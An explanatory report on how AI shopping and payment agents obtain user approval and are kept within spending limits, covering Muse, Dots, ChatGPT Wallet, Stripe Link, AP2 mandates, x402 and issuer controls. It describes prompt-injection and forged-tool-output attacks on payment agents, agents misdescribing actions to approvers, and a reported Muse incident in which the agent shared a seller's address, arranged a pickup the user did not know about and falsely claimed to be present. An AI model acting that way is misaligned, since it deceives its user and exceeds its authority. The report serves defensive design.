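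Users can add their own rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests one that forbids sending a message until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients. The agent has to interpret this rule because it is written in ordinary prose. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepts rules that software can match exactly. In an example from OpenAI, Codex must ask before running any command that begins with `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule doesn't cover the same command with an option inserted before `view`. Software applies an exact rule the same way every time, but the rule's author has to think of every way to write the command.

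With an amount threshold, the agent asks for approval only when a payment exceeds a set amount. The system should also limit total spending, because many small payments can add up to a large sum. A fake supplier might send an invoice for the usual amount, so the agent should also ask before first paying a new account, however small the payment.

A company can also let the model judge when to ask for approval. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to do this in its Model Spec, a document on their intended behaviour. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the latest version, in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order it if they do. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not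 ask. It would be hard to separate these two orders with a fixed list, since both are small purchases of cake.

Harder cases are less settled. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model how to handle difficult choices. A malicious page can also influence a model's judgement, so it is safer to let the model ask extra questions but never skip one that a fixed rule requires.

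### Muse and Dots

Both products ask before spending money, but they give users different control over everything else.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Approval every time | Approval for every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet |
| Other actions | The user can let Muse take some steps without asking, and chooses how long that permission lasts | Built-in rules determine when to ask, and the user can adjust them with Custom Rules |
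| Work nobody has requested | Can review connected email and report anything important | Can read connected sources and save private notes |
| What the user can inspect | Past and planned actions, and every permission the user has approved | Current tasks, recent results and what the Dot is watching |

Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a Dot that noticed a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved. The Dot asked at a sensible point, because finding the omission needed only read access, while sending the invoice affected somebody else.

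OpenAI enforces this division when a Dot works without an assignment. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the Dot's research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither the Dot nor the user's Custom Rules can override these limits. This restriction is stronger than an approval requirement because a distracted user has no request to accept by mistake. The Dot can still save notes, though, and a false note could mislead it in a later task.

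OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a Dot acts on assigned work. A Dot also needs the user's approval to fill in a saved login. ChatGPT Wallet adds a biometric check to purchases, but Tom's Guide notes that a Dot can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website. Tom's Guide therefore recommends the same spending rule for every payment method. It also warns against treating a budget as an instruction to buy, because someone who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker may only want to know what is available.

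OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. This interrupts the user less often, but the agent then has to work out whether the earlier permission covers its next action.

An agent handling a sale can make arrangements its user doesn't know about. Matt Robb used Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. The buyer came to the building at about 9:15 p.m., according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, and at 9:27 Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" although Robb was not available.

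This is Robb's account, supported by his screenshots, and Meta was investigating it in late September. It is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used authorization it already had. Mint suggests that Muse may have treated the pickup as part of the task. If so, Sentinel might have allowed it as already permitted. Muse's rule for purchases would not have applied, since Robb was selling.

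### What "buy the cheaper flight" leaves out

A user can misjudge what they have agreed to even when they give the instruction themselves. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find a flight to Denver for the weekend. The agent reports one for $180 and one for $210, and the traveller replies, "Buy the cheaper flight."

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $180 | $210 |
| Departure | Saturday, 6:10 a.m. | Friday, 7:30 p.m. |
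| Checked bag | $45 extra | Included |
| Cancellation | No refund | Full refund until the day before |

Flight A is cheaper only if the traveller doesn't check a bag. With one checked bag, it costs $225, which is $15 more than flight B. The traveller would also miss Friday evening in Denver and lose the whole fare if the trip were cancelled. Even with no attacker involved, the agent could follow the instruction exactly and buy the wrong ticket.

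Before it pays, the agent should turn the instruction into a specific proposal. The approval should name the exact action, here one ticket for this passenger on this flight and date, with one checked bag and these refund terms. It should name who gets the money, since a booking site may sell the same seat on worse terms than the airline does. It should also state the total price, including the bag and any fees.

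The approval also needs an expiry time, because fares change and an approval given at noon should not cover a purchase at the next day's price. If the fare rises to $225 while the traveller is still reading, the agent has to ask again. The approval should also work only once. If the airline's confirmation page fails to load, the agent must not use the same approval to buy a second seat.

### Binding the approval to the action

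*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows. When the agent writes the request, the approval often fails the second condition, because the user consents to the agent's description, which may be incomplete or false.

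They also examined ten software packages for building and running agents. In eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether an approval was tied to the action, and in four of these the details could change after the user had agreed. By their reading, none of the packages keeps a record of approval that an outsider could verify. Developers can close several of these gaps with extra work, but switching on the approval step alone does not close them.

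For comparison, the team built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU). It closely resembles SUDP, the protocol for using a secret one operation at a time, but pays more attention to what the user sees. A gateway outside the agent's reach handles each request in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to a tool. The gateway rewrites it in a standard form, Δ, which lists the action, all its details, every recipient and an expiry time. It then computes a fingerprint, *h* = H(JCS(Δ)).
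2. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. Reasons to ask include a new recipient, an amount over a threshold and a destructive action. By default, the gateway also asks once a user's agents go beyond five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data.
3. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway has built from Δ. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a separate box marked as untrusted. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs *c* = H(JCS({*tag*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*})).
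4. The gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the Δ it stored. If the agent has sent different details in the meantime, the gateway refuses.

JCS is a standard way of writing data so that the same content always produces the same text, and H is a hash function. The *tag* is a fixed label, *id* identifies the approval, and *n* is a value used only for this approval. If the user also allows similar actions in future, *g* identifies that standing grant.

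As in SUDP, any change to Δ after the approval, such as a higher fare, invalidates the signature. The signature covers the baggage and refund terms only if the agent includes them in its call to the airline, and a click on a booking page may leave them out.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an approval works only once and only for the action the user approved. The proof that it works only for that action assumes that the phone displays the right card, that only the user can register the first passkey, and that the user decides based on the card, not the agent's explanation.

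### What the trials found

The team ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers, one of which read the main details on a card but sometimes missed a difference. With this approver, four kinds of attack that altered or reused an approval succeeded every time when the approval did not name the action, but never succeeded against ASU.

Protecting a user from a misleading request is harder. The researchers replayed 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, with the agent lying about what it was doing. When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, the rate fell to 3% for an approver who compared the card with the task. It stayed at 54% for an approver who believed the agent's explanation, and fell to 5% only when the researchers removed that explanation from the card. A product that displays the agent's explanation may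 therefore lose most of the card's benefit.

Some products now let a language model approve actions in place of a person, so the team also tested 15 models in this role. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. In one test, the agent was about to send an email to an extra person the user had not mentioned. All 15 models approved the email based on the description but refused it when the card listed both recipients.

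The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

In tests of ASU, asking for approval on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. But the tests never let an attacker control that computer's display, which is when a phone should help most. Even with limits on how many requests it could send, an agent that kept asking got a simulated person to approve a harmful request 45% to 60% of the time. ASU also cannot stop a harmful action if its policy allows the action without asking, or if the card describes it accurately and the user approves it anyway.

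### Interruptions and habit

A person who has approved thirty harmless requests in a row may not read the next one carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. Asking for approval less often reduces this risk, but more actions then go ahead unreviewed.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off over sessions of ten tasks, with an approver who became more likely to say yes after each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. But 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the system no longer asked about, so the approver made fewer mistakes only because they had fewer decisions to make.

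The researchers chose how quickly the simulated person tired, and other choices changed the ranking of the policies. The study had no human participants, so these percentages do not measure how often a tired person approves a bad purchase. They do show why counting requests is not enough, since removing some helps only if the rest concern the actions most likely to do harm.

The number of approval requests also depends on the work. In harmless AgentDojo tasks, systems that tied each approval to an action made 0.75 requests per task on average, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the setting. At the average rate, someone who gave an agent 20 such tasks in a day would answer about 15 requests. Confirming only purchases would usually mean far fewer requests, which is one reason Muse can require purchase confirmation without tiring people.

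### Confirming every purchase, or setting rules in advance

Supporters of having the user confirm every purchase can argue that a tap takes seconds, while returning an unwanted order can take days. The user sees the final price and terms, which nobody could have known when writing a rule in advance, and can catch mistakes such as a flight on the wrong day. The user also doesn't have to predict what the agent might do wrong.

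Waiting for approval is a bigger problem when an agent works overnight, because a cheap fare may disappear before the agent's owner wakes up. People can also become careless about approving repeat purchases. An office manager who has approved the same supplier's invoice eleven months in a row may approve the twelfth without looking at the account number.

A user who sets rules in advance can think about a supplier once, when she has time, and hear from the agent only when something is unusual. Clubic reports that the Model Spec includes a similar case, in which a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, with an exception concerning the supplier's bank details. In another example, the model must propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. It must then stay within both, even if exceeding them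 would serve the user's interests.

These examples depend on the model following its instructions, but ASU can enforce a standing grant in software. The recipient and account stay fixed, and only the amount (up to a cap) and short pieces of free text can vary. The grant also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

Hastily approving a standing grant does more damage than hastily approving one payment. In one scenario, the agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a different recipient. Offering standing grants reduced this attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the simulated approver read the main details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because approving a grant also approved its later uses.

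Rules that approve payments in advance make most sense when the recipient stays the same and the payments change little from month to month. They suit flights poorly because the date, baggage and refund terms differ each time and the traveller has to choose among them. For groceries, a user could confirm the first order and then let a rule cover later ones from the same shop, up to a weekly cap. Raising that cap should need a separate approval, because otherwise the agent could increase its own spending limit without breaking the rule.

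## What the agent pays with: virtual cards, tokens and signed mandates

Once the user or a preset rule has approved a purchase, the agent needs a form of payment the shop will accept. The user's own card number would work at almost any online shop, but the agent, or a thief who had copied the number, could keep using it after the purchase. Payment companies therefore offer agents more limited substitutes, most of which still rely on the ordinary card system.

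### An ordinary card payment

Suppose a runner buys a $104 pair of shoes online without an agent.

1. She types her card number, expiry date and security code into the shop's checkout page. The shop sends them, with the amount, to its payment processor, a company that handles card payments for merchants.
2. The processor passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network works out from the number which bank issued the card and forwards the request to that bank, the issuer.
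3. For card authorization, the issuer checks that the card is active, that she has enough credit and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. If it approves the request, it sets aside $104 of her credit.
4. When the shop ships the shoes, it submits the final amount, which is clearing. The issuer charges her account, and the banks settle with each other.

According to *Issuing for agents*, Stripe's documentation for companies that give cards to agents, a purchase usually settles within one or two days of authorization. The final amount can differ from the authorized one, for instance because a restaurant adds a tip or a supplier makes a mistake. In one of Stripe's examples, the issuer authorizes $75 and the merchant later charges $92. Someone therefore has to compare the two amounts after settlement, even if the card has a limit.

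Most payment products for agents keep this sequence and change only what the shop receives at the start.

### A card number for one purchase

Stripe's Link wallet supplies single-use cards to Muse, Grok Bot and other agents. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that Anthropic has also built Link into Claude Duet, a research-preview app for small businesses. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports that agents' purchases through Link grew 38-fold in the month before 29 September. Stripe didn't publish the number of purchases, so the growth may have started from very few.

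The printer cartridge purchase followed Link's main steps: the agent sends a spend request, the user approves it, and Link creates a restricted card whose number the agent types into the checkout page. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Dan Hill explains that the user links the agent to the wallet through OAuth, so the agent can ask for money but can't see the cards and bank accounts stored there. When the agent pays, the authorization request goes to the issuer of the virtual card, and Link takes the money from one of the stored cards or accounts. With Muse, the user can approve the amount in the conversation.

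A deceived agent could still put a misleading explanation in the spend request, a weakness Kodathala and colleagues tested, but the card's restrictions don't depend on the explanation.

Exame reports that Muse can pay with the user's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link directly. At other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase.

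techAU warns that some shops refuse virtual cards. A card that closes after one charge also causes problems when a shop bills two parcels separately or the purchase is a subscription, so a business can instead give each of its agents a longer-lasting card. Stripe lets the business restrict such a card to certain kinds of merchant, such as airlines and hotels for an agent that books travel, and attach an order number to match each charge to a task.

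### A token for shops that sell to software

Link can also give the agent a Shared Payment Token, which works without a payment form. The agent orders through an interface the shop has built for programs, and the shop's system returns the items and the total. Once the user approves, Link creates a token that it can restrict to this seller, amount and currency. The agent sends the token with the order, and the shop uses it to request payment through Stripe without receiving the user's card number.

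Buying this way is more reliable than clicking through a website. The agent receives the price as data, so it can't mistake an advertisement for the checkout button, though a misleading product description could still fool it. A business can create the same kind of token from a card it has issued to its own agent.

The drawback is that the shop has to take part. OpenAI and Stripe faced this problem with Instant Checkout, a feature they announced in 2025 for buying products inside ChatGPT. It used their Agentic Commerce Protocol, in which ChatGPT sends the order to the shop's own system, so each shop had to adopt the protocol or connect through Stripe. According to Stripe, businesses that used other payment companies could adopt the protocol too. Instant Checkout struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI next chose a method that works on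 the shop's existing website.

### The network token in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The agent again types a substitute card number into the checkout page, but here the card network issues the number and links it to the user's own card account.

PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, uses OpenAI's help pages and terms to explain how ChatGPT Wallet is set up. The user enters the card in a separate form, not in the chat. A payment company receives the full number, and OpenAI gets only a tokenized version and details such as the last four digits. The bank may ask for a code or an approval in its own app. At launch, the wallet accepted only credit cards issued in the United States, which excluded debit and virtual cards.

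In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks a Dot named Rufus for a gift costing about $100. The Dot suggests a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax, and the user agrees. The purchase then takes five steps:

1. The Dot prepares the order on the shop's website and stops before payment.
2. The user reviews the shop, the items, the total of $66.30, the card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring charge.
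3. The user taps "Approve" and confirms with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. If the device can't do this, the user opens a link or scans a QR code and approves on a phone signed in to the same account.
4. The card network creates a payment token with its own card number, expiry date and security code.
5. The Dot enters the token at the checkout. The network matches it to the real card, and the issuer authorizes or declines the payment as usual.

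The charge goes to the user's ordinary card, so the user keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes. The bank can still decline a purchase that the user has approved. The last four digits on the receipt may not match the physical card, so the total and the order number are better ways to identify the charge.

The biometric check makes it hard for the agent, or a thief who has only the ChatGPT password, to approve a purchase. If the phone does the check itself, OpenAI doesn't receive the face or fingerprint data. The check confirms who approved the order, but not whether they read it.

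Each approval also leaves a record of what the user authorized. OpenAI's terms limit the approval to the shop, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen, and require a new approval if anything important changes before payment. If the shop added $15 for shipping after the user's face scan, the Dot would have to ask for approval again. The terms define what counts as authorized, but software still has to detect the change.

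OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Link had hidden card details since April and also required approval for each purchase, so the claim to be first depends on the added security check. OpenAI and Link both plan to let users approve purchases in advance within limits. OpenAI expects these limits to cover spending, product categories and time periods, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

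### Paying at an existing checkout

Shops can accept two of these three methods without changing their payment forms.

| What the agent uses | Where it pays | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual card from Link | The ordinary checkout page | Accept virtual cards and not block the agent |
| Shared Payment Token | An ordering interface for software | Offer the interface and accept the token |
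| Network token from ChatGPT Wallet | The ordinary checkout page | Not block the agent, and recognize its payments as legitimate |

An agent with a working payment method may still fail to complete a purchase. Many shops have spent years blocking programs that buy up tickets or limited-edition trainers, and these defences may stop a legitimate agent before it reaches the checkout. If the agent gets through, a fraud system may cancel the order. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) concludes that merchants will have to make most of the changes.

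OpenAI has published a guide asking shops to let requests signed with Web Bot Auth through their firewalls and to check that their fraud systems read the user information in the `Forwarded` request header. It is also working with four fraud-prevention companies and three payment companies, including Stripe, so that their systems recognize purchases made by agents. A shop that already uses one of these companies may need to make few changes of its own.

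### Signed mandates

A shop that receives a virtual card number can check whether the issuer will pay, but not what the user allowed the agent to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds this information through mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. Google introduced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its work on passkeys.

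*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's current specification, defines two kinds of mandate, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions before the agent has found a product, and a closed mandate covers one finished order.

| | Open form | Closed form | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | What the agent may buy | One specific checkout | The shop |
| Payment Mandate | The budget and the permitted cards or accounts | The amount for that checkout | The credential provider, the card network where it takes part, and the shop's payment processor |

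The credential provider is the company, such as a wallet provider, that supplies the card or token. Version 0.1 of AP2 used Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, names that still appear in older descriptions. An Intent Mandate roughly corresponds to today's open mandates, and a Cart Mandate to a closed Checkout Mandate.

If the user is present, she reviews and approves the finished order, and the closed mandates carry a signature made on her behalf. If she is away, she approves only the open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. In both cases, she consents on a Trusted Surface, AP2's term for a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so the other parties must also run their checks in ordinary code.

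### Shoes under $120

Suppose the runner wants her agent to buy running shoes in her size for less than $120, including delivery, while she is at work. Suppose also that the shop and the wallet support AP2 and these conditions.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for running shoes in her size and an open Payment Mandate for less than $120 on her Visa card. She reviews and approves both on the Trusted Surface, and they are then ready for use with her signature. Both include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them. They also have an expiry time, which AP2 recommends making as short as the task allows.
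2. The agent finds a pair for $104. The shop sends back the checkout, with the item, the price and the delivery terms, and signs it.
3. The agent creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this order. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's signed checkout. The agent signs both with its private key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to her wallet company, which checks the signatures and the conditions. If everything is in order, the company supplies a payment credential.
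5. The agent sends the credential to the shop with the Checkout Mandates. The shop makes its own checks and starts the payment, and its processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout.
6. The shop returns a Checkout Receipt. The processor returns a signed Payment Receipt to the agent and the wallet company, and in some cases to the network.

If *O* is the open Checkout Mandate, *M* the closed one and *J* the shop's signed checkout, the main part of the shop's check is:

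Valid(*K*ᵤ, *O*) ∧ Valid(*K*ₐ, *M*) ∧ *h* = H(*J*) ∧ *C*(*J*)

*K*ᵤ is the key for the runner's signature, *K*ₐ is the agent's key named in *O*, and *h* is the fingerprint in *M*. H is the hash function that produces the fingerprint, *C* stands for her conditions, and ∧ means "and". The order fails if any part is false. For example, if the agent swaps in a $118 pair after signing, the fingerprint no longer matches, even though $118 is within the budget. The wallet company checks the Payment Mandate in a similar way, including whether 104 < 120.

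Splitting the mandates also gives the runner some privacy. The wallet company needs the amount and the fingerprint but not the full order, and the agent must show each party only the conditions needed for that party's check. Someone could still work out the order by guessing common orders, computing their fingerprints and looking for a match. The specification therefore requires the shop to use a type of signature that includes a random value, which makes the signed checkout impossible to guess.

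### Who really signs, and what the shop has to support

AP2 leaves the exchange of products, prices and orders to a separate commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires a shop to advertise that it supports mandates, sign every checkout it returns, and reject any order that arrives without a valid Checkout Mandate. Once the shop and the agent's platform have agreed to use mandates, neither may go back to an unprotected checkout, because an attacker could then avoid the checks by leaving the mandate out.

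UCP allows two ways to sign for the user. In one, her bank or card network issues a digital credential, and her wallet signs with a key tied to that credential. In the other, the company that runs the agent's platform obtains her consent and signs with its own key on its own server. The shop then has evidence that the platform vouches for her approval, but no signature from her. Platform signing is easier to introduce because users don't need a new kind of credential from their bank, but a dishonest or hacked platform could sign for a purchase the user never saw.

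The specification is also still changing. The UCP document points out that version 0.2 of AP2 contradicts itself about which signature methods a shop may use. One part allows only methods that use a random value, while another allows any method if the checkout contains enough unpredictable data. Two companies could therefore both follow AP2 and still reject each other's signatures.

### What the signatures prove

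If all the signatures are valid, the companies can show which conditions the runner or her platform approved, what the shop offered, that the agent's key approved that offer, and that nobody has changed these documents since they were signed. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant as evidence in a dispute, but the protocol doesn't define how a bank should use them.

The signatures can't show that the shoes suit the runner. The shoes may pinch or have too little cushioning for her, and the shop may have described them wrongly. A mandate can include only conditions that software can test, such as size or price, and AP2 requires an exact method for evaluating each one. A mandate therefore can't require that the shoes be "comfortable on long runs".

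A valid order can still be a bad purchase. Suppose another shop sells the same pair for $89, and a malicious review persuades the agent to ignore that offer. The $104 order still meets every condition. An attacker could also steer the agent to a poor pair for $119.99. The open mandate protects the runner from a $400 order, but for anything below $120 she depends on the agent's judgement.

A deceived agent might also try to buy two pairs. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the other party rejected its previous attempt, but the agent is the part of the system most likely to break rules. If it presented the same mandate to two shops, neither would know about the other's order, and both orders might pass. The wallet company receives both Payment Mandates, so it is best placed to refuse the second.

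### x402 and purchases of a few cents

Cards work badly for very small payments because processors usually charge the merchant a fixed fee on top of a percentage. If the fixed fee is 30 cents, a service that sells one answer for one cent loses money on every sale. An agent might need thousands of these answers, such as single entries from a database of shoe prices.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in 2025 for payments between programs, as Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* recounts. It uses stablecoins, which are digital coins designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which web servers have had available since the 1990s but rarely used. A typical purchase takes four steps:

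1. The agent requests the data from the service's web address.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of exactly that amount to that address.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server, or a company working for it, checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The server then returns the data.

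The agent doesn't need an account with the service, a card or a checkout page, but the service has to support x402. As with other secrets, a component outside the agent's machine should hold the wallet's private key and sign each payment, because anyone who copies the key can empty the wallet.

The signed transfer proves that the wallet authorized the payment, but not that the user wanted the purchase. A developer can add AP2 mandates to provide that evidence. AP2 includes sample code for an agent that pays through x402 while its user is away.

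### When a payment is final

A card payment can be undone for some time after it is made. Before clearing, the shop can cancel the authorization, and the issuer releases the money it has set aside. After clearing, the shop can refund the charge, and the cardholder can ask the issuer to dispute it. The runner can therefore get her $104 back if the shoes never arrive, even if the shop won't cooperate.

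A stablecoin transfer becomes final once the blockchain has confirmed it, often within seconds or minutes. There is no card issuer to reverse the payment, so the buyer normally gets the money back only if the seller sends a new payment. The company that issues a stablecoin may be able to freeze coins, for example after a theft, but it doesn't offer a general process for handling buyers' complaints. Sellers benefit because they can deliver data at once without worrying that the buyer will later reverse the payment.

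A buyer who spends one cent on a useless answer loses almost nothing. But an agent stuck in a loop could make 50,000 such purchases and spend $500, with no bank to ask for the money back. Nobody could approve that many payments by hand, so automatic controls have to check each one before it goes through. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, launched a product in May 2026 that lets agents hold and spend USDC within preset limits, according to Cointelegraph.

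A prepaid wallet is a cruder protection. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay that users of Claude and ChatGPT can fill from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. The agent can then spend the money at any merchant that is set up to deal with agents. If the user puts in $20 and doesn't turn on automatic top-ups, the agent can lose at most $20.

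## How a limit on purchases is enforced

An agent with a prepaid wallet can spend only what the wallet holds. Most agents, though, pay from a card or account that can cover far more than they should spend, so someone has to set a limit and software has to check each purchase against it. How well the software enforces the limit depends largely on where it runs.

### Where the limit can sit

An office manager might let an agent spend $100 a month on supplies. She can write the limit in the prompt, but the model then has to track and add up every purchase since the start of the month. It may get the sum wrong, or text on a malicious web page may lead it to conclude that an urgent order doesn't count.

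Ordinary code in the agent's own software can add up spending correctly every time and check it against the limit. But an agent with a terminal may be able to change the limit or send a payment request without running the check. Fireblocks, which provides digital wallets to companies, warns that its agent software for x402 payments has no limit per purchase or per period. The software can refuse a payment that the wallet can't cover. Otherwise, it pays whatever the merchant asks unless a rule outside the agent prevents it.

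Fireblocks puts those rules in a policy service that it runs itself. The agent never has the wallet's private key, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks signs only if the company's rules allow it. A company can cap each payment (at $1, for example, if the agent buys only small pieces of data), cap the total per hour or day, restrict the recipients, and require a person's approval above a certain amount. These rules still apply if an attacker takes over the agent's machine.

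An agent can hold a card's number, but the issuer approves or declines each charge at authorization. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* explains that a business can set limits per purchase or per period and restrict charges by the merchant's country or type. If the business sets no limit, Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day. A limit on one type of merchant doesn't apply to others, so a card limited to $40 a week at fast-food restaurants could still be used to buy a $400 printer unless the business also blocks other types of merchant.

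A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it only under its own rules, so it can enforce a spending limit without a company's server. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists faulty code and poor protection of keys among the remaining risks. Zellic's *Spending limit can exceed available settlement balance* describes a minor coding flaw in the payment product Hyperbeat Pay. Users could set a limit higher than the money available, so a system that relied on the limit might approve card payments that later failed.

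A company can also give the agent a separate wallet and put little money in it. Fireblocks recommends adding only the agent's working budget and topping it up on a schedule. A stablecoin wallet cannot pay out more than it contains, even if the company has set every other rule incorrectly. However, the balance doesn't control what the agent buys, and with automatic top-ups it limits only how fast the agent can spend, not the total.

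| Where the limit sits | Can the agent ignore it? | Can the agent alter it? | Can the agent route around it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, by mistake or after an injection | Yes, if the instructions are in a file it can edit | It has no need to |
| Agent's software | Not while the check runs | Yes, if it can edit the code or settings | Yes, if it can contact the payment service directly |
| Wallet's policy service | No | Only with a credential that permits changes to the rules | Only with another means of payment |
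| Card issuer | No | Only with a credential that permits changes to the card | Only with another means of payment, apart from some late charges |
| Smart contract | No | Only if the contract gives the agent's key that right | With another means of payment, or through a flaw in the code |
| Prepaid balance | No | Only if it can add money | Only with another means of payment |

The agent can often easily find another way to pay, such as the office manager's own card saved in her account at a stationery shop. If the agent uses that card, the $100 limit on its virtual card does not apply. She needs to remove saved cards from every account the agent uses, or set a limit on those cards too.

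### What an outside check stopped

A limit outside the model should hold even when an attacker fools the model. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this with attacks from a public contest. From March to August 2026, people competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to persuade a payment agent at a simulated bank to make transfers its policy did not allow. They made 4,371 usable attempts.

Uchibeke replayed the attempts against 14 models from eight developers. In one version of the test, every transfer the model requested went straight to the bank. In the other, a separate program first compared the transfer with a written policy and blocked it if it broke a rule. Everything else was the same. Each attempt belonged to one of five policy levels:

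| Level | Largest payment | Permitted recipients | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | Anyone | None |
| 2 | $2,500 | Three | None |
| 3 | $500 | One | A daily cap |
| 4 | $1,000 | One | Further caps, an audit code and protection against duplicate payments |
| 5 | No payments | No one | None |

The main comparison uses levels 2 to 4, where the policy allowed some recipients and not others. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Payments still succeeded in 25,370 of the runs with the check, so the program was not blocking everything. Those runs came from 790 contest sessions, and Uchibeke calculates that the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.38% per session.

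In 112 of the 140 wrong payments, contestants had written a message that looked like output from the bank's own verification tool and said that the tool had approved the recipient. This worked on seven of the models. It could not work on the program, which compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation as input.

At level 5, the policy allowed no payments, but the prompt told the model to try the transfer tool anyway. The program refused all 9,385 requests. Models often tried again in the same run after a refusal, so a limit has to hold against repeated requests.

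The benchmark is much better evidence for lists of permitted recipients than for spending limits. At levels 2 to 4, the program refused 187 of 25,640 transfer requests. It refused 148 of those because of the recipient and 13 because the amount was over a limit. Uchibeke also counted a failure only when the money went to the wrong recipient, so the 140 failures would not include an excessive payment to a permitted one.

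All the requests in the test came from attacks, so it can't show how often the program would block a legitimate purchase. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but has released the results so that others can recalculate them. Five of the 14 models sent nothing to a forbidden recipient even without the check. Uchibeke argues that the owners of these models still need a check, because a contest with small prizes does not show how they would fare against more determined attackers.

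### Counting money the agent has already promised

A limit on total spending has to include purchases that the issuer has authorized but the merchant has not yet charged. The amount set aside for such a purchase is a reservation. If *S* is the amount already settled, *R* the total of all reservations and *L* the limit, the system should approve a new amount *a* only if:

*S* + *R* + *a* ≤ *L*

Suppose the agent's limit is $100. It has spent $60, and a $25 order of paper has not yet cleared. It asks to buy a $20 stapler. The total would be $60 + $25 + $20 = $105, so the system declines the purchase. The agent can spend at most $15 more. If the system had counted only the $60 that had cleared, it would have approved the stapler, and the agent would have gone $5 over the limit when the shop charged for the paper.

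The system also has to check the limit and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Suppose $50 remains and the agent submits two $30 orders in two browser tabs at the same moment. If the steps are separate, the following can happen:

1. The system checks the first order and finds that $30 fits within the remaining $50.
2. Before recording a reservation for it, the system checks the second order and also finds $50 remaining.
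3. It approves both and reserves $60.

Each check was correct when the system made it, but together they allowed $10 too much. If checking and reserving are a single step, the system can't check the second order until it has reserved $30 for the first. It then finds $20 remaining and declines the second order. Databases have long offered ways to do this, because banks and ticket sellers have the same problem.

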